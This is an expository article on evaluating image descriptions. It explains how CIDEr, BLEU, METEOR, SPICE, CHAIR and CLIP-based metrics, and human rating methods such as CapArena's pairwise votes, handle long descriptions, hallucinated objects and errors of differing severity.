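### Why long descriptions score close to zero

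LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 69.6 to 0.3 when its average answer grew from 14.5 words to 49.5. Two parts of the CIDEr-D formula contribute to this drop. The first is cosine similarity, which falls as a text gains n-grams that the references lack. If none of the added n-grams matched and they had average weight, this increase in length would reduce the score to a little over half its earlier value. The second is the length penalty, which multiplies the score by less than one billionth when an answer is 39 words longer than the reference. The result is close to zero whatever the extra words say.

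A metric that compares the text directly with the image scored the long answers slightly higher than the short ones, 0.813 against 0.785. This at least suggests that the drop in CIDEr does not mean the long answers were much worse.

At 14.5 words, the penalty removes only about a fifth of LLaVA-1.5's score, so most of the gap between its brief captions and InstructBLIP's must come from wording. IDEFICS-3's default answers averaged 123.6 words but scored 8.3, more than LLaVA-1.5's much shorter default answers. Because the penalty is so steep, those points presumably came from a minority of short answers, which the average length hides. A model can therefore raise its CIDEr score by occasionally answering in one sentence, even if its long descriptions are just as good.

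The other metrics fall less steeply, as their formulas would suggest. InstructBLIP's BLEU-4 score fell from 41.2 with the brief prompt to 9.8 with the default one. BLEU has no penalty for long candidates, but every unmatched n-gram lowers precision. If the longer answers had contained only the same matches as the brief ones, the score would have been about 8.5. LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-4 score, by contrast, was already only 8.1 with the brief prompt and barely changed.

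InstructBLIP's METEOR score fell from 31.8 to 25.0, a much smaller drop, because METEOR puts most of its weight on recall and a long answer can still match the words in the reference. But references of about ten words contain little to match. The additional details in a long description add nothing to recall, and they lower precision.

Vedantam and colleagues had reason to add the length penalty. The human descriptions in their main test set averaged 8.8 words, and a candidate several times that length was more likely to be padded than careful. The penalty became a problem when models began to write paragraphs and researchers still scored those paragraphs against single sentences.

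### Short answers to visual questions

Questions about a picture might seem easier to grade, since the answer can be a single word. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a widely used set of such questions, collected ten human answers to each and scored a model's answer as

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Before comparing answers, a program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. After that, only an exact match counts. Suppose ten people say what the children in the doughnut photograph are eating, and seven write "doughnuts", two "donuts" and one "dessert". A model that answers "doughnuts" scores 1, "donuts" scores 2/3 and "dessert" 1/3. "They are eating doughnuts" and "pink doughnuts" both score zero, although both contain the most common answer and the second is more informative than "doughnuts" alone. *Visual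 question answering* (2025), a survey, notes that exact matching can mark "dog" wrong when the expected answer is "dogs".

The rule can also be too generous. If at least three people answer "yes" and at least three answer "no", both answers get full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an earlier review, reports that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71%, when it should ideally score about 50%. According to the same review, the rule works poorly for longer answers, and 27% of the answers in another dataset, Visual7W, have three or more words.

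Looser matching brings back the difficulties of grading captions. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the three-person rule. It rejects similarity between word meanings because that measure can treat "left" and "right" as nearly the same, and it rejects BLEU and ROUGE because they are better suited to whole sentences. A VLM tested under the three-person rule has to give the same short answer as the annotators, so its score depends partly on whether it follows their format.

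## Do the scores catch a fluent description that is false?

In the beach example, the false sentence about a cat outscored the true one about a puppy because it shared more words with the reference. Researchers measure how well a metric catches false statements by having it score two similar captions of one picture, one correct and one slightly wrong. The metric succeeds if it scores the correct caption higher. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

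### One wrong noun

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017), Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues made 297,268 such pairs from COCO captions. A program replaced one noun in each caption with another of the same general kind, such as "dog" in place of "bird". It replaced only nouns that occurred in more than one of the picture's captions, and used only replacements missing from COCO's list of objects in the picture. It then kept the false caption for each picture that a captioning model scored as most plausible.

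FOIL was meant to test models, but it also works for testing metrics. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* reports how often each metric scored the original caption above the altered one. ROUGE did so in 54.6% of pairs, BLEU-4 in 66.2%, METEOR in 70.1%, SPICE in 75.5% and CIDEr in 85.7%. The best result was 97.3%, for RefFLEUR, which has a VLM grade the caption using both the picture and the references.

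People judged 92.9% of a sample of FOIL captions correctly by majority vote among three raters. RefFLEUR's higher score doesn't show that it is better than people, because the raters had a harder task. They had to say whether each caption was right without a second caption for comparison. Some of the answers counted as mistakes were due to errors in COCO, such as an original caption that called a bicycle a motorcycle.

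The low scores of ROUGE and BLEU-4 probably come from ties between the true and false captions. Every correct noun in FOIL occurs in at least one other caption of the picture, while the wrong noun usually occurs in none. Swapping in the wrong noun can therefore lower a word-overlap score or leave it unchanged, but rarely raises it. BLEU-4 gives both captions zero if neither shares a four-word run with a reference, and ROUGE-L stays the same if the noun falls outside the longest matching sequence. The results therefore depend heavily on how the test counts ties. *CLIPScore* (2021) breaks them at random in a different pairwise test, which gives a metric credit for about half of them. If the FOIL results count only outright wins, ROUGE's 54.6% means its score fell in just over half the pairs and mostly stayed the same in the rest.

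FOIL is also an easy test for reference-based metrics because the references always contain the right answer and the two captions differ by only one word. A metric can score "a brown dog is running on the beach" above the same sentence about a cat, yet still score the cat sentence above "a puppy sprints along the sand". FOIL has no pairs like the second, where the true caption is worded differently from the false one.

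### Captions that people corrected

Another test uses errors from real model output. In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to correct any errors in captions that three models had written for 1,405 photographs, changing as little as possible. The annotators left 864 of the 5,208 captions they received unchanged.

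In their survey of metrics, Berger and colleagues used the remaining pairs to test how often a metric gives the corrected caption the higher score. The table shows their results alongside those for FOIL. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their accompanying text, to measure how well a caption matches the picture. RefCLIPScore combines that measure with the caption's similarity to the references.

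| Metric | What it compares the caption with | FOIL | Reformulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | references | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| BLEU-4 | references | 66.2% | 49.8% |
| METEOR | references | 70.1% | 66.3% |
| SPICE | references | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| CIDEr | references | 85.7% | 54.3% |
| RefCLIPScore | image and references | 91.0% | 74.9% |
| CLIPScore | image | 87.2% | 80.8% |

CIDEr drops from the best of the five dominant metrics to just above chance because the annotators' instructions counted leaving out a key element as an error. In a sample of 100 edited captions, 73 edits added information, 43 replaced something and only six removed something (one caption could have several edits). Many of the "wrong" captions were therefore true but incomplete. A model trained to imitate the annotators made the same kind of edit, changing "There is a bench on the side of the road" to "A bench on the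 side of the road next to a body of water". If none of the references mention the water, such an edit adds five or six unmatched words and lowers the caption's precision.

Reformulations is therefore partly a test of omissions, whereas FOIL tests only false statements. METEOR and SPICE drop less than CIDEr, probably because both explicitly reward recall. The two CLIP-based metrics swap ranks. References help catch a wrong noun when several people have named the right one, but they hinder scoring when the improvement is a detail the reference writers left out.

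Correcting a model's errors may also do little for its overall score. In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, Van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) found that only 20% of the descriptions from a leading model of the time were free of errors. They corrected the most frequent types of error by hand, one type at a time. Correcting each type raised the BLEU score by 0.2 to 1 point. By comparison, InstructBLIP lost 31 points when a change of prompt made its answers longer.

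### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a metric that looks only for invented objects. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) works in four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make them singular.
2. Match the words to 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, using a list of synonyms. "Player" counts as a person, for example, and a "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
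3. List the objects in the picture, using both COCO's labels and the objects named in the reference captions.
4. Count any object that the caption mentions but the list lacks as a hallucination.

The results give two rates, and lower is better for both:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The third step needs both the object labels and the reference captions because each omits some objects. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out many objects that the labels include. With only one source, CHAIR would count too many real objects as hallucinations.

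One model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is invented, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. CIDEr gave this caption 0.87 and gave another model's accurate caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", only 0.54. SPICE also scored the false caption higher, 0.22 to 0.13, while METEOR scored the true one slightly higher.

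Rohrbach and colleagues tested the older metrics more broadly by calculating how strongly caption scores correlated with the absence of hallucinated objects. Across three models, the correlations for CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, with SPICE highest each time. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the models they studied contained a hallucinated object, and models trained to raise CIDEr often hallucinated more.

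The researchers also stopped one model from naming absent objects and compared its captions before and after. For a picture with no cat, the caption changed from "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" to "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". CIDEr fell from 69.7 to 52.5, while SPICE rose from 12.1 to 23.5.

CHAIR would catch the false caption "Two children sitting at a table eating pizza" for the doughnut photograph, since pizza is one of the 80 objects on its list. It would miss the invented milkshake, which isn't on the list. It also ignores colours, actions and positions, and it accepts any listed object that a reference writer mentioned by mistake.

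A model can also get a perfect CHAIR score by naming no objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions.

Researchers still use CHAIR, now often on much longer texts. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). CHAIRₛ rises sharply with length. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others. A caption with three objects then has a 14% chance of including at least one invented object, while a description with 20 objects has a 64% chance. CHAIRₛ would be over four times as high for the longer texts, although the model is equally reliable in both.

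*ALOHa* (2024) removes the fixed list. A language model extracts the objects from the candidate, and the metric measures how close each is in meaning to the objects in the references or those found by an object detector. It pairs the two sets to maximize total similarity. A candidate object with no close match is a likely hallucination. ALOHa can therefore check for a milkshake, but it would also flag a real one if neither the references nor the detector included it.

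*BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) compares metrics on nocaps-FOIL, which repeats the noun swaps on pictures that include objects outside COCO's categories. Average precision measures how well a metric's scores separate false captions from true ones. ALOHa's published average precision is 69.3 out of 100. CLIPScore reaches 70.0, and EXPERT, a VLM trained to grade captions, reaches 91.1.

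Success on pairs can be misleading. In the same comparison, CLIPScore was higher for the true caption in 87.5% of pairs, but a randomly chosen true caption outscored a randomly chosen false one, usually about a different picture, only 73.7% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a single caption is true, because they have no corrected version to compare it with.

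### Right words, wrong person

A description can be false even when every object, attribute and action in it appears somewhere in the picture. Ananthram and colleagues call these failures of *attachment*. In their example, a painting shows three figures, and the one on the right, a muscular man in blue robes, pours water from a vessel. One description says this correctly and adds that the central figure wears a white cloth. The other says that all three figures are nude and that the central one pours the water. BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE all scored the second description higher. So did BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare word meanings, and CAPTURE, a newer metric related to SPICE.

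As a shorter example, suppose the reference is "a man in a blue robe pours water beside a man in a white cloth", and the candidate is "a man in a white cloth pours water beside a man in a blue robe". The candidate has the wrong man pouring, but it uses the same words. Only one of its 14 pairs of adjacent words, "cloth pours", is missing from the reference. Its BLEU-4 score is 0.88, higher than the 0.59 for the cat sentence, which had a single wrong noun.

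SPICE would give the same candidate a perfect score. Its list of facts includes a man in a robe, a man in a cloth and a man pouring water, but it labels both men "man", so the list doesn't show which of them is pouring. SPICE can detect a swap between a man and a dog, but not one between two people described by the same noun.

A score that compares the text with the picture can still miss a false description. Gomes and colleagues also report results for SugarCrepe, a set of short captions with several kinds of planted error. CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 93.6% of the time when the false one named a wrong object, but only 61.2% of the time when the false one swapped two objects that were both in the original.

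### One error in a long description

The longer a description is, the less a single error affects a word-overlap score. If a 150-word candidate copies its reference exactly except for one wrong word in the middle, its BLEU-4 score is 0.98. An accurate description in different words would score far lower.

Ananthram and colleagues had art history students compare pairs of long artwork descriptions written by four VLMs and judge which had fewer mistakes, or whether they were equal. SPICE agreed with the students about mistakes on 41.3% of the pairs, and about which description left out less on 55.0%. Even the best metrics in the comparison agreed with the students about mistakes only 62.8% of the time.

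Gomes and colleagues built LongCapVLCP, a test with planted errors, from detailed human descriptions. They had GPT-4o change an object, attribute, action, number or position, or swap who was doing what to whom. Apart from a separate set of errors about text in the image, every change comes after the 77th token, where CLIP cuts off its input. CLIPScore's accuracy was 0% because it processes only the identical openings and so gives the original and altered descriptions the same score, which the test evidently counts as a failure.

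A version of CLIPScore built to read longer texts reached 66.7%. The larger version of BEiTScore, the metric Gomes and colleagues propose, reached 90.7%, and EXPERT reached 94.3%. These are again results for pairs. When the researchers measured how often a true description outscored a false one across the whole set, EXPERT reached only 70.3% and BEiTScore 68.5%. They tested only metrics that do not use references, so the results do not show how the five dominant metrics would perform.

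### Should all errors count equally?

People find some errors worse than others. In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, Van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues (2020) had people rate descriptions that each contained one kind of error about a person. Wrong clothing colours received the lowest ratings, followed by wrong gender, wrong clothing type and wrong age, although not all the differences were statistically significant. For a photograph of a tennis player in a yellow shirt, "a man wearing a red shirt" was a worse error than "a man wearing a yellow coat". Each phrase has one wrong word, so a metric that only counts matching words gives them the same score. Van Miltenburg and colleagues conclude that this partly explains why text-similarity metrics agree poorly with human ratings.

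Heracleous (2022), in *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the experiment with English speakers, who also rated some kinds of error as worse than others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, ran a version in Chinese with 25 students and eight photographs. Each false description differed from a correct one by a single character. When students could see the picture, they rated descriptions with gender errors about 28 points lower on a 100-point scale than those with age errors, and descriptions with colour errors about 20 points lower. They rated descriptions with the wrong type of clothing about the same as those with age errors.

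The order differs slightly from that in the 2020 study, which used online workers and also showed them a correct description, but both studies found colour and gender errors to be worse than errors of age and clothing type. Students judged colour and clothing-type errors more harshly when they saw the photograph than when they had only a correct description for comparison. Most of the language models that Sun and colleagues tested were too lenient about colour.

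CIDEr gives extra weight to rare words, which has no obvious connection with how much a reader would mind a mistake. CHAIR treats an invented spoon and an invented person as equally serious. It also misses the error that Sun and colleagues' students rated worst, because it counts both "man" and "woman" as "person".

The right weights also depend on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study by MacLeod and colleagues (2017) of how visually impaired people respond to automatic captions. Some preferred captions that covered more of the picture, while others cared more about correctness. A caption with one extra detail and one extra error could therefore be better for the first group and worse for the second.

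## What do human ratings of descriptions measure?

Researchers use human ratings as the standard for testing metrics and also to compare models without a metric. Either way, the result depends on which question the raters answered, what they could see and how carefully they read.

Berger and colleagues found that captioning researchers collect human judgements in five ways. The most common is to show people two captions and ask which is better. Asking people to rate single captions on a scale is almost as common. Some researchers ask yes/no questions, such as whether a caption describes every object. Others ask people to use a caption to find the right picture in a set, or to answer questions without seeing the picture.

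The rating collections used to test metrics also differ in what they measure. For Flickr8k-Expert, English speakers rated 5,822 captions from 1 to 4. People wrote all of these captions, but some were written for a different photograph, so a metric can do fairly well by detecting mismatches. In Composite, raters scored captions separately for correctness and thoroughness, but researchers usually test metrics against the correctness scores alone, so a metric can ignore omissions without doing worse on the test.

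### Scoring one description at a time

A single score from 1 to 5 leaves each rater to decide how bad an error is and how much a missing detail matters. Kasai and colleagues tried to make these decisions explicit. They scored 500 COCO photographs, each with one human caption and four from models, using the formula

total = (precision + recall) / 2 − penalties

Raters score precision and recall from 1 to 5 each. They deduct 0.1 points for a small grammatical slip, 0.5 for a lot of needless detail, and 2 for a sexualised comment about someone's body.

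One photograph shows a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. A model's caption mentioned the red hydrant and the water but not the rainbow, so it scored 5 for precision and 3 for recall. The human caption included the rainbow and scored 5 for both. CIDEr scored the model's caption higher, at 205.2 compared with 120.5 for the human caption.

Raters also had to mentally correct a caption's mistakes before scoring its recall, so that no mistake counted twice. When a model described an otter with two frisbees as "a dog playing with a frisbee", they gave it 3 for precision, then corrected the animal and the number of frisbees and gave it 4 for recall. Without this rule, a specific but mistaken caption would lose points for both precision and recall, while a vague one would lose points only for recall.

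Separate scores also let users choose the weights, which can change which caption ranks higher. In the otter example, Kasai and colleagues would give "a dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" 3 for precision and 5 for recall. With equal weights it averages 4, ahead of "there is something on something", which averages 3. If precision counts three times as much as recall, the useless second caption ranks higher, with 4 against 3.5.

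On average, the human captions scored 4.56 and the best model's captions scored 4.25. The gap was larger in recall than in precision. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

### CapArena and pairwise comparison

Cheng and colleagues first tried a 1-to-5 scale for the long descriptions in CapArena. Most descriptions covered the main content of the picture, and raters found it hard to grade them precisely. The raters' scores were inconsistent, so the team switched to pairwise comparison.

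The photographs came from DOCCI, a collection of everyday scenes with long, human-written descriptions. The team compared these descriptions with those of 14 VLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. They used ten differently worded prompts so that no model would benefit from a particular phrasing. The raters were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. They saw the photograph and two anonymous descriptions, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

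Their guidelines told them to

- check objects, colours, numbers, positions and postures
- reward coverage of important content
- penalise hallucinations heavily
- prefer the shorter of two equally informative descriptions
- imagine that a visually impaired person had asked about the picture

In one comparison, the raters preferred a human's description of a kitten leaping at a dog's face to a model's description of it standing on its hind legs. In another, they judged "a woman" accurate but less informative than "a deity or spiritual figure" as a description of a person in a mural.

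Between October 2024 and February 2025, the raters cast 6,522 votes at an average of 142 seconds per vote, or about 257 hours of work in total. Each of the 15 contestants took part in about 870 comparisons on average, so adding another model with the same number of votes would take about 34 hours.

### From votes to a ranking

Cheng and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength score s. The probability that raters prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

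P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, A should win about 62% of their comparisons, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. If B's score is also 0.5 higher than C's, A is 1.0 ahead of C and should beat it about 73% of the time, even if no rater has compared A with C.

A program finds the scores that best predict the votes by minimising

Σ (1 / q_t) × (−log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the choice made in vote t, and q_t is the probability of selecting that pair of contestants for comparison. The weight 1/q_t is needed because the platform selected pairs unevenly. It favoured pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most, so that raters spent more time on contestants of similar strength. The team then recalculated the ranking from 1,000 random resamples of the votes to estimate how uncertain each score was.

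The model assumes that a single score for each description can explain all the preferences. If most raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its coverage, no set of three scores can reproduce those preferences.

### Do models now describe pictures better than people?

GPT-4o matched or beat the human writers in CapArena, which Cheng and colleagues report as a first for detailed descriptions. Most of the open models ranked well below them. When the team examined individual pairs, they found that the human writers sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included, such as posters in a window behind a yacht.

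A description can win a pairwise comparison and still be wrong. GPT-4o described a car wedged under a pickup truck as having its front end in the air, when its rear was. The result also depends on who wrote the human descriptions. DOCCI's descriptions average 122 words, about half the length of the museum descriptions collected by Ananthram and colleagues. When art history students marked what GPT-4o had left out of the museum descriptions, it had covered only about half of the text. This shows that matching the DOCCI writers is easier than replacing a museum's description. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is half as good as an expert, because one expert might also leave out much of what another mentions.

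In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM whose descriptions also beat human ones, which people had spoken aloud and a language model had tidied up. GPT-4.1 chose the winners, so the result is evidence about human preferences only to the extent that GPT-4.1's choices match people's.

### Marking and correcting errors

A vote doesn't show which words the voter based it on. To collect that information as well, Ananthram and colleagues gave 24 art history students two tasks when building DOCENT, their dataset of judged artwork descriptions. All the students could see the artwork and the museum's description of it.

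Half of the students compared pairs of descriptions for mistakes, omissions and overall quality, each time using a five-point scale that ran from one description being "much better" to the other being "much better". This took about five minutes per pair. The other half marked the exact words that were wrong in a model's description, then the parts of the museum's description that the model had missed. This took about 18 minutes per description, or $6.60 at the students' pay of $22 an hour.

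Showing raters the museum's description helps them notice things they might overlook, but it also influences what they count as missing. The students marked only omissions from the museum's text, so a model received no credit for a relevant detail that the museum had left out. For their overall judgement, they were asked to choose the description that would better replace the museum's. These ratings therefore measure closeness to an expert description as well as accuracy.

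Raters can also correct a description instead of marking it. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had annotators do this for six models' descriptions of 196 short video clips. Each model wrote an overview of the clip and, separately, a timeline describing every few seconds. Annotators either accepted each overview and timeline entry or corrected it and recorded the type of error.

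In one clip, a person wipes a tiled wall with a cloth. A model mistook the person's two hands for two people and described these people squeezing and twisting the cloth together. The correction changed 58 of the overview's 77 words, and the annotator labelled the problem a factual error.

These labels showed differences between the models that the acceptance rates did not. Annotators accepted 58.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's overviews and 54.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they recorded factual errors in the timelines of 46.4% of Qwen's captions and 30.3% of Gemini's. Gemini divided the video at the wrong points in 18.1% of captions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen. The better choice of model therefore depends on whether a user needs accurate timestamps or accurate facts.

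The size of a correction is a poor measure of how serious the error was. Changing "left" to "right" alters one word but could reverse the meaning, while an accurate but awkward sentence might need complete rewriting. The corrected overviews also kept a median of 93.5% of the model's original words, so the corrections show what an annotator would not accept, which may differ from what the annotator would have written from scratch.

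### How well do raters agree?

If two careful raters often disagree, a single rater's vote is a weak test of a metric. The table shows the agreement figures for these methods, but the figures can't be compared directly because they are based on different statistics.

| Method | Time per judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall scores (Kasai and colleagues) | not reported | kappa 0.86 for precision, 0.82 for recall |
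| Pairwise comparison (Cheng and colleagues) | 142 seconds | same choice in 78% of pairs in one check, 68% in another |
| Pairwise comparison with an expert description (Ananthram and colleagues) | 5 minutes | alpha 0.51 for mistakes, 0.41 for omissions, 0.46 overall |
| Marking errors (Ananthram and colleagues) | 18 minutes | overlap score of about 0.61 for mistakes, at least 0.75 for omissions |
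| Correction (Khedia and colleagues) | not measured | not measured |

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both allow for agreement by chance. Alpha is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. An alpha of 0.41 means that the students disagreed about omissions 59% as much as they would have by chance.

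Kasai and colleagues' high kappas partly reflect their procedure. One rater scored the captions, and a second checked those scores and changed them where necessary. People may accept a score they would not have chosen themselves. Khedia and colleagues similarly had a reviewer check each correction and got a kappa of 0.961. They say this measures how rarely the reviewer changed a verdict and does not replace two independent judgements.

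For CapArena, Cheng and colleagues had different raters repeat 400 randomly chosen comparisons, and the choices matched in 78.2% of them. A second check used 100 comparisons at each of four levels of difficulty. Agreement averaged 68.3%, ranging from 81% when the two models were far apart in the ranking to 62% when they were closest. The paper does not explain why agreement was higher in the first check. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since 78.2% is close to the agreement on the easiest pairs alone.

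These percentages include agreement by chance, which makes them look much better than DOCENT's alphas. If raters chose each description 45% of the time and declared a tie 10% of the time, they would agree on 41.5% of pairs by chance, and 68.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46. That is close to DOCENT's alpha of 0.46 for overall quality, although DOCENT's artworks are more complex than CapArena's photographs.

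Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement in their first check to differences in what raters considered important, not to mistakes. The DOCENT results fit this explanation, since students marked many of the same omissions but agreed less about which of two descriptions had the worse omissions. Some of the overlap in their marks is due to chance, however, because they marked about half or more of each museum description as missing.

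People can also disagree widely about how well a text reads. In *VELA* (2025), people rated long captions for descriptiveness, relevance and fluency, and the researchers compared each person's ratings with those already in the dataset. An automatic metric came closer to the dataset's fluency ratings than individual people did, by 14.6 and 32.9 points on two test sets. The metric may predict these ratings better without measuring fluency better. If nearly all the captions were fluent, people would have had little basis for ranking them.

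Most papers don't report enough for readers to judge how reliable the ratings are. In Berger and colleagues' survey, few papers report how well their raters agreed, and only 19 of the 94 papers with human evaluation report whether the differences are statistically significant. In Khedia and colleagues' study, the top four models had acceptance rates between 69.8% and 72.7%. Each model was rated on 172 clips, which makes each rate uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so the order of those four models is weak evidence of which is better.

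### Errors that raters overlook

Together, two descriptions as detailed as DOCCI's would contain about 132 objects, attributes and relations. A CapArena rater who spent the average 142 seconds on such a pair would have about one second for each, including the time spent reading both texts. Raters probably check the details that stand out or that differ between the descriptions, and an error that both descriptions share can't affect their choice.

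Khedia and colleagues' results suggest that people find more errors when they read a caption in smaller pieces. Annotators recorded factual errors in 23.3% of overviews and in 33.9% of the timelines from the same captions. They recorded camera errors, such as describing a moving camera as a moving object, in 2.7% of overviews and 12.8% of timelines. They also rejected at least one timeline entry in 35.1% of the captions whose overviews they accepted.

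Some of this difference comes from the texts themselves. The timelines were longer and had a separate field for camera movement, so they contained more claims that could be wrong. An overview can also be accurate even when the timeline is faulty. The experiment therefore shows that judging only a summary misses many errors in a model's output, but it doesn't show how many errors annotators missed in the summaries they read.

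### Length and style

Always choosing the longer description would match 58.5% of the CapArena votes, even though voters were instructed that longer was not better. This preference may not be a bias, since a longer description has room for more correct details. The DOCENT students, however, tended slightly to prefer the shorter description.

*MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, reports a study in which raters compared captions for 5,000 images. The instructions warned them that long captions "may sound detailed but include fabricated content". The longer captions from Gemini and another VLM, InternVL3-8B, still received higher ratings than the original captions and a smaller model's captions. Raters could answer "neither" if both captions were inaccurate, but the researchers discarded those votes. The ratings therefore show which captions people preferred,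 and could stay the same even if every model became less accurate.

Raters' comments help to explain such preferences. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), five volunteers chose the best of three captions for each of 100 images. The paper's own system, PAGER, won 389 of the 500 votes. The volunteers praised its fuller coverage and its transitions but found some of its phrasing formulaic. They thought one competitor's captions read too much like lists and noticed that the other's left things out. The vote combines these reasons, so it can't show how much of PAGER's lead would remain if all three systems wrote in the same style.

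Style can also decide the result when the systems are similarly accurate. In *RefCaptioner* (2026), evaluators ranked five video captions by overall preference and naturalness. They separately checked whether the captions linked supplied pictures of people and objects to the right phrases. All the models did well on this check, but evaluators clearly preferred RefCaptioner's captions. The evaluators were right to consider style because the instructions mentioned naturalness, but this means their ranking doesn't measure visual accuracy.

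### Readers who cannot see the picture

Many researchers give accessibility as a reason for generating descriptions, but the raters in CapArena and DOCENT were sighted, as were Kasai and colleagues. Asking sighted raters to imagine a blind reader is an imperfect substitute for asking blind people, because sighted raters have seen the picture and can fill in whatever a vague description leaves out. They may also not know which details a blind person would want. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that involving blind and low-vision people directly would improve future work.

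Blind readers can judge whether a description is clear, well organised and relevant to what they are doing. In the 2022 study of Wikipedia images by Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, blind and low-vision readers cared about relevance to the article. Raters in CapArena could not assess this kind of relevance because they saw each photograph without context. *When More Words Say Less* cites research that found that reference-based metrics are biased against the preferences of blind and low-vision readers.

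A blind reader's rating can't establish accuracy, however. If a model adds a milkshake to its description of the doughnut photograph, the sentence may sound as plausible as a true one, and a blind reader can't easily detect the mistake. The reader could even rate the description highly because of the invented detail. Researchers therefore need sighted people to check the facts and blind people to judge whether the description is useful.

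One method in Berger and colleagues' survey comes closer to testing both. People answer questions about a picture using only its description, and the researcher knows the right answers from the picture, so an invented or omitted detail can lead to a wrong answer. The test covers only the details in the questions, and its value for blind readers depends on whether they would want to know those details.

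## How well do the scores agree with human ratings?

On one-sentence captions, the five dominant metrics agree only weakly with human ratings, but most newer metrics do better. On detailed descriptions, some metrics do worse than random guessing, while a VLM used as a grader ranks models in almost the same order as people do.

### Short captions

Berger and colleagues tested the five dominant metrics and seven newer ones on five collections of human ratings. They ran every metric themselves, because different software can give different scores for the same metric.

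| Collection | Captions | Human rating | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | written by people, some for other pictures | 1 to 4 | Kendall's tau-c |
| Flickr8k-CF | written by people, some for other pictures | share of crowd workers who said the caption describes the picture | Kendall's tau-b |
| Composite | two from models and one from a person per picture | correctness, 1 to 5 | Kendall's tau-c |
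| THumB (Kasai and colleagues' ratings) | four from models and one from a person per picture | precision and recall, minus penalties | Pearson |
| Polaris | from ten models | 1 to 5, rescaled | Kendall's tau-c |

Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of captions and checks whether the metric and the human ratings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

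Tau-b and tau-c adjust the denominator for ties, which are common when people have only four or five ratings to choose from. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line. The results below are multiplied by 100.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | THumB | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | references | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
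| ROUGE | references | 32.3 | 19.9 | 32.5 | 18.7 | 46.2 |
| METEOR | references | 41.8 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 18.5 | 51.2 |
| CIDEr | references | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.5 | 22.4 | 52.1 |
| SPICE | references | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 50.9 |
| MPNetScore | references | 54.7 | 35.3 | 54.7 | 40.4 | 53.6 |
| CLIPScore | image | 51.4 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 31.9 | 51.5 |
| BLIP2Score | image | 52.5 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 44.9 | 53.7 |
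| Polos | image and references | 56.4 | 37.8 | 58.0 | 43.4 | 57.8 |

If there were no ties, BLEU-4's 30.8 on Flickr8k-Expert would mean that it ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, and Polos's 56.4 would mean 78%. Random guessing would get 50%. On THumB, CIDEr's 22.4 means that a straight-line fit to its scores explains 5% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 20% for BLIP2Score.

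The columns can't be compared, even where they use the same type of coefficient. Tau-b, for example, can't reach 100 if people give many captions the same rating while the metric gives each a different score. If people accept one caption in five and reject the rest, a metric that scores every accepted caption above every rejected one would still reach only 57. The low figures for Flickr8k-CF may therefore reflect its ratings more than the quality of the metrics.

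Like BLEU and CIDEr, MPNetScore never uses the picture, but it compares the meanings of whole sentences instead of matching words. It beats all five dominant metrics on every collection, and beats CLIPScore too. Much of the dominant metrics' weakness on short captions must therefore come from how they compare texts rather than from the references themselves. A weighted sum of the five scored 43.7 on Flickr8k-Expert, slightly below CIDEr alone, which suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes.

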